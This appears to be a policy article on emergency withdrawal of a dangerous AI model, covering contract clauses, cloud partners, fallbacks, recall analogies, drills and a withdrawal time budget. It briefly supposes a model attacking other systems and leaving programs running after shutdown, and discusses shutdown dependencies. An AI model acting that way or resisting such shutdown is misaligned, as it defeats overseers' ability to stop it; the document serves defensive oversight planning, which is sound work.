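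If a model is withdrawn because it has a dangerous ability, the developer should notify customers just after access ends. If it is withdrawn because it is unreliable, giving a hospital an hour's warning may prevent more harm than it causes. O'Brien and colleagues recommend keeping customer records that let the developer contact safety-critical users first. A developer could use a vague message about "safety" to avoid explaining its decision, so the clause should require it to explain as much as it safely can.

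#### Cloud partners and resellers

A cloud partner could insist on judging the evidence before it removes the model, to protect itself from a false alarm or from a developer trying to move customers to its own API. But the partner may have no virologist available on a Friday night to assess the evidence. A better clause requires the partner to block the model before disputing the decision, provided the developer has already stopped offering the model through its own channels. O'Brien and colleagues likewise want partners that hold a model's weights to be required to comply with the developer's decisions.

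Resellers should have to stop supplying the model and pass the notice on to their customers, whom the developer often doesn't know. They will probably want the developer to cover any refunds they owe, which is reasonable when the developer made the decision to withdraw the model.

#### Refunds and the fallback model

Refunding unused fees removes one of the customer's strongest grounds for complaint. The developer should estimate the bill before it releases the model, so that it doesn't hesitate over the amount in an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could pool such losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. The pool would have its own reason to investigate a suspicious withdrawal. O'Brien and colleagues also advise excluding emergencies from uptime promises, which could otherwise put pressure on a developer to restore a dangerous model.

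Customers can decide in advance whether a fallback model takes over automatically or only when they choose it. The fallback clause should hold the price for a while so that the developer doesn't profit by moving everyone to a more expensive model.

#### Restoring access

O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for re-releasing a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, with testing that ideally involves outsiders. If the developer alone decides when to restore the model, it may accept a weak fix to stop losing revenue. An outside reviewer makes that harder but may be slow to clear a false alarm. The contract should also set a deadline for the developer to either restore the model or announce its retirement, because customers need to know whether to rebuild their software.

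### A sample clause

> *A lawyer would have to adapt this illustrative clause to the rest of the contract and the governing law.*
>
> 1. The Provider may withdraw a Model without advance notice if its chief executive decides in good faith, on written evidence, that the Model poses a severe risk to people, critical infrastructure or the Service, and that available safeguards cannot reduce the risk in time. Cost, capacity and commercial strategy are not grounds for withdrawal.
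> 2. The Provider's duty officer may make the same decision. That decision lapses after 24 hours unless the chief executive confirms it.
> 3. A withdrawal applies to all customers and to every version of the Model, including fine-tuned versions, reserved capacity and the Provider's own products.
> 4. The Provider will notify the Customer within two hours after access ends and explain the reason as far as it safely can. A Customer that supplies the Model to others must then stop doing so and pass on the notice.
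> 5. The Provider will offer a fallback model for 60 days at no higher price. If the Customer declines it, the Provider will refund unused fees for the Model.
> 6. An independent reviewer will examine the evidence within 30 days. After a confirmed withdrawal, the Provider may restore the Model only if the reviewer agrees that it is safe. If the Provider has not done so within 90 days, it must announce the Model's retirement.
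> 7. This clause prevails over order forms, published notice periods and service levels. A withdrawal under it is not a breach, and paragraph 5 sets out the Customer's only remedies. If the reviewer finds bad faith, the Provider must instead compensate the Customer for the missing notice, without a cap.

Under this clause, the developer could cut off the law firm on Friday evening even though the firm had done nothing wrong. The firm could still dispute whether the risk was severe, but only after losing access to the model. If the developer had made an honest mistake, it would have to provide only refunds and a cheap fallback, because the clause requires it only to act in good faith.

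The last sentence is a large concession, and many developers would ask for a high cap instead. They should hesitate to remove it entirely, because it is customers' main protection against withdrawals made on a pretext.

The version for a cloud partner needs one more sentence: "The Partner will block all requests to the Model within 60 minutes of the Provider's order and may dispute the order only afterwards." The partner must also put a matching right to block requests into its own customer terms. Otherwise, an order would force it to breach either its contract with the provider or its contracts with customers.

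### Lessons from product recalls

Companies that sell medicines, medical devices and food already deal with dangerous products that have passed through several intermediaries. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published advice on recalls that covers many of the same problems.

| Recall practice | Equivalent for an AI model |
| --- | --- |
| A current written plan for carrying out a recall | A withdrawal plan that names the staff |
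| Codes that identify each batch | A fixed version name in every request log |
| Distribution records kept for longer than people are likely to use the product | A list of channels kept for as long as anyone holds the weights |
| Notice to direct buyers, who stop distribution and warn their own customers | Notice to cloud partners and resellers |
| A "correction", which fixes the product where it is | A new filter that leaves the model available |

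The first three practices come from the FDA's advice on preparing for a recall, which FindLaw reproduces, and the fourth comes from eCFR's *Recall communications*. The FDA defines a correction as a repair, adjustment or similar step taken without moving the product elsewhere.

Much of this is only recommended, but for foods with certain hazards, US rules require a written recall plan that assigns responsibility for each step, according to FindLaw. A similar duty for AI developers would impose little burden, since it would require them to prepare without specifying when they must withdraw a model.

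Borrowing terms from product recalls also helps keep developers from using an emergency as a pretext for retiring a model. New Mexico State University explains that a "market withdrawal" is not a recall, because it covers minor violations that the FDA would not take legal action over. AI developers could similarly separate emergency withdrawals from ordinary retirements and stop using emergency language for the latter.

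The comparison with medicine recalls has limits. A company recalling tablets has to persuade people to check their medicine at home, whereas the operator of a hosted model can shut it down centrally. A regulator can also question a company's reasons for recalling a medicine. Until AI has a similar regulator, the contract has to provide for an independent reviewer.

### The withdrawal plan

*Deployment Corrections* divides the work into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery, a sequence its authors adapted from cybersecurity. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), adds that developers need set thresholds and continuous monitoring to support these measures. For a withdrawal, preparation comes down to six tasks:

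1. *List every channel.* The list should show who can reach the model, how they reach it, where it runs and who holds a full copy. It also needs every alias, fine-tuned version, reserved-capacity contract and private extension.
2. *Name people with authority.* Each company needs a duty officer who can act without calling a meeting. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a shared playbook for developers, cloud companies and regulators that sets out who is responsible, what each can do and when they must inform one another.
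3. *Choose fallback models.* Staff should test each one for the danger that might force the withdrawal, then run it under a full load. Chizhik (2026), in *Frontier model offline by official order*, gives customers the same advice, because a fallback that has never carried real traffic is only an assumption.
4. *Prepare the orders and messages.* Staff can write most of the partner's instruction, the customer notice and the error message beforehand. They should need to add only the model's name and the reason.
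5. *Rehearse.* The plan should include exercises at night and with key people missing.
6. *Check that requests fail.* Staff should send test requests through every channel and region and keep trying for several hours, in case someone restarts an old server.

Drills have some support in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes NVIDIA's commitment to regular safety drills. NVIDIA's framework also mentions discontinuing a model if serious misuse risks emerge. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends that AI companies, computing providers and government agencies run regular tabletop simulations, in which staff talk through an imagined emergency.

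A tabletop exercise can reveal that nobody knows Amazon's after-hours phone number, but not whether the shutoff mechanism works. The developer can test that when an old model reaches its announced end date, by closing it with the emergency procedure and timing each step. Customers have already had notice, so the test causes little disruption. A planned retirement doesn't test how partners react to surprise, so the developer should sometimes call them without warning and ask them to block a model that exists only for the exercise.

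When staff test that requests to a withdrawn model fail, the test account may still receive a good reply from a fallback, so they have to check which model wrote it. On Microsoft Foundry, requests to a retired model return error 410, "Gone". This is better evidence than a status label, because "Deprecated" means in Microsoft's documentation that existing customers can still use the model, but in its API that the model has stopped working.

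The normal switch may also fail. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues that a deployment must never create dependencies that prevent an emergency shutdown. If such dependencies exist and losses follow, the company should use other means, such as cutting network connections or revoking login credentials. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that large users of cloud computing, particularly those training models, have a direct line to cloud operators who can switch off the hardware on request. If a model runs on shared machines, this should be a last resort because it could also stop unrelated services.

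### Automatic replacement and what it misses

When Microsoft retires a generally available model, it automatically moves customers who pay for standard access to a replacement, region by region, on a schedule it publishes in advance. On 31 March 2026 it retired two versions of GPT-4o and moved their standard customers in eight regions to GPT-5.1, which had not previously been available through that type of access. Customers can turn the upgrade off, but their software then stops getting answers when the model is retired.

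In an emergency, the operator should change the order of work and block the dangerous model everywhere before bringing up the fallback, because moving one region at a time leaves the model running in the others. The operator may also have no replacement ready, because Microsoft normally picks one only 90 to 120 days before a retirement.

*Reserved capacity* does not upgrade automatically. Microsoft doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that customers buy enough capacity for a particular workload. A new model may handle fewer requests on the same machines, so an automatic switch could leave them without enough. The customer can start an in-place migration, which takes 20 to 30 minutes without downtime, but this doesn't help if nobody is available to start it. In an emergency the operator should block the old model and let these customers get errors until they move. They can reuse the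 capacity they paid for, since Microsoft's units of reserved capacity work with different models.

*Batch jobs* are large sets of requests that a platform works through later, often overnight. In an ordinary retirement, Microsoft's customers set up the new model and resubmit their jobs. In an emergency, closing the API may leave thousands of accepted requests queued for the dangerous model. The operator has to cancel them and hold back any results that customers haven't collected.

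Fine-tuned versions can remain in use after the original is retired, as they do on Microsoft Foundry. AWS says that Bedrock customers who customised a model before its notice period began can create certain new deployments of it during that period. An emergency order therefore has to block new deployments as well as stop existing ones.

Microsoft's lifecycle policy doesn't mention *running agents*, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task in many steps. When the model is withdrawn, an agent's next request will either fail or go to the fallback. An agent that fails halfway through a payment run may have paid some suppliers and not others, and if it starts again, it may pay some suppliers twice. Its owner should make it save its progress and, if the model changes, wait for a person.

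If the danger is that the model can explain how to make a virus, the operator might let trusted payment agents finish the current step. If the model itself is attacking other systems, the agents have to stop at once. Their owners should also revoke the agents' passwords and access keys, because a program the model has already started may keep running without it.

### A time budget

Suppose a developer decides at 6 p.m. on a Friday to withdraw a model from its app, its API and two cloud platforms. The table shows the timeline for the slower cloud partner, since other work can happen at the same time. The durations are assumptions, but they are similar in scale to the four hours and 38 minutes that Anthropic's API took to stop after the government's order in June.

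| Step | Prepared | Unprepared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record the decision and confirm the right to withdraw | 10 min | 2 h |
| Reach someone at the partner who can act | 15 min | 2 h |
| Partner checks the request, its contracts and the evidence | 30 min | 6 h |
| Partner removes the model in every region | 1 h 30 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Find and close remaining versions and queued jobs | 15 min | 2 h |
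| Test every channel | 20 min | 30 min |
| Total | 3 h | 14 h |

The prepared developer finishes at 9 p.m. on Friday and the unprepared one at 8 a.m. on Saturday. Preparation saves 11 hours, half of them in the partner's check. Faster engineering contributes almost nothing, because both partners take the same time to remove the model.

If each developer needs half an hour to close its own API after recording the decision, the unprepared developer closes its API by 8:30 p.m. But the model stays on the partner's platform until 5:30 a.m., nine hours later.

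For the prepared developer, the removal step takes half the total time. The partner could shorten it by blocking requests at the login first and removing the model from its machines afterwards. If blocking took 15 minutes, the whole withdrawal would take an hour and three quarters.

These totals leave out the time before the decision. In O'Brien and colleagues' night-time scenario, diagnosis alone takes up to four hours, longer than the prepared developer's entire withdrawal. A dispute about the evidence could take days. The plan should therefore set a deadline for deciding and allow a temporary stop while experts argue.

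### How an outsider can judge preparedness

Public safety grades are weak evidence of whether a company can carry out an emergency withdrawal. The experts behind the 2026 AI Safety Index relied on public documents and companies' survey answers, and did not audit working systems, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. *AI Debris* (2026) uses the term "paper compliance" for organisations that have the right documents but lack the capacity or clear responsibility to act on them.

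A vendor could fully meet the definition of an off-switch in *Beyond Training* (2026) and still have no procedure for immediately withdrawing one model from all customers. The paper defines an off-switch as documented procedures for limiting use, suspending a customer, retiring a model version with notice and closing the whole platform. It found four vendors that partly met this definition.

An assessor could look for these warning signs and ask for the matching evidence:

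| Sign that a developer is unprepared | What an assessor could ask to see |
| --- | --- |
| Only one person can order a withdrawal | The duty rota and the log of a night-time test call |
| The contracts mention only misuse or legal orders | The emergency clauses for customers and cloud partners |
| The sales team knows of channels that the safety team does not | The channel list, checked against a sample of invoices |
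| The fallback is a newer version that may share the danger | Its safety tests and the spare capacity set aside for it |
| Nobody can say how long the last drill took | Timed records, the faults staff found and proof that they fixed them |
| A partner's email is the only proof of removal | Failed test requests from accounts outside the company |

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* recommends similar methods for audits in general, including confirming who holds each role and checking what the company did about earlier findings. An assessor should interview the night staff as well as the head of safety, because the night staff may never have seen the plan.

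Developers may refuse to hand over their agreements with cloud partners. They could instead show the assessor only the removal clause, in confidence, and have the partner confirm that it is still in force. If they refuse that too, the assessor should assume that the partner has no duty to remove the model.

The most informative test would be an unannounced drill. The assessor could choose an evening, name a model due to retire that week, and ask the developer to withdraw it everywhere, while sending requests from separate accounts to check whether it is still available. Customers would have to agree in advance to lose the model a few days early. The developer might object that the drill could disrupt its service. That objection is fair for a popular model, but a developer that can't safely remove even a little-used model at short notice isn't ready to withdraw its most popular one.
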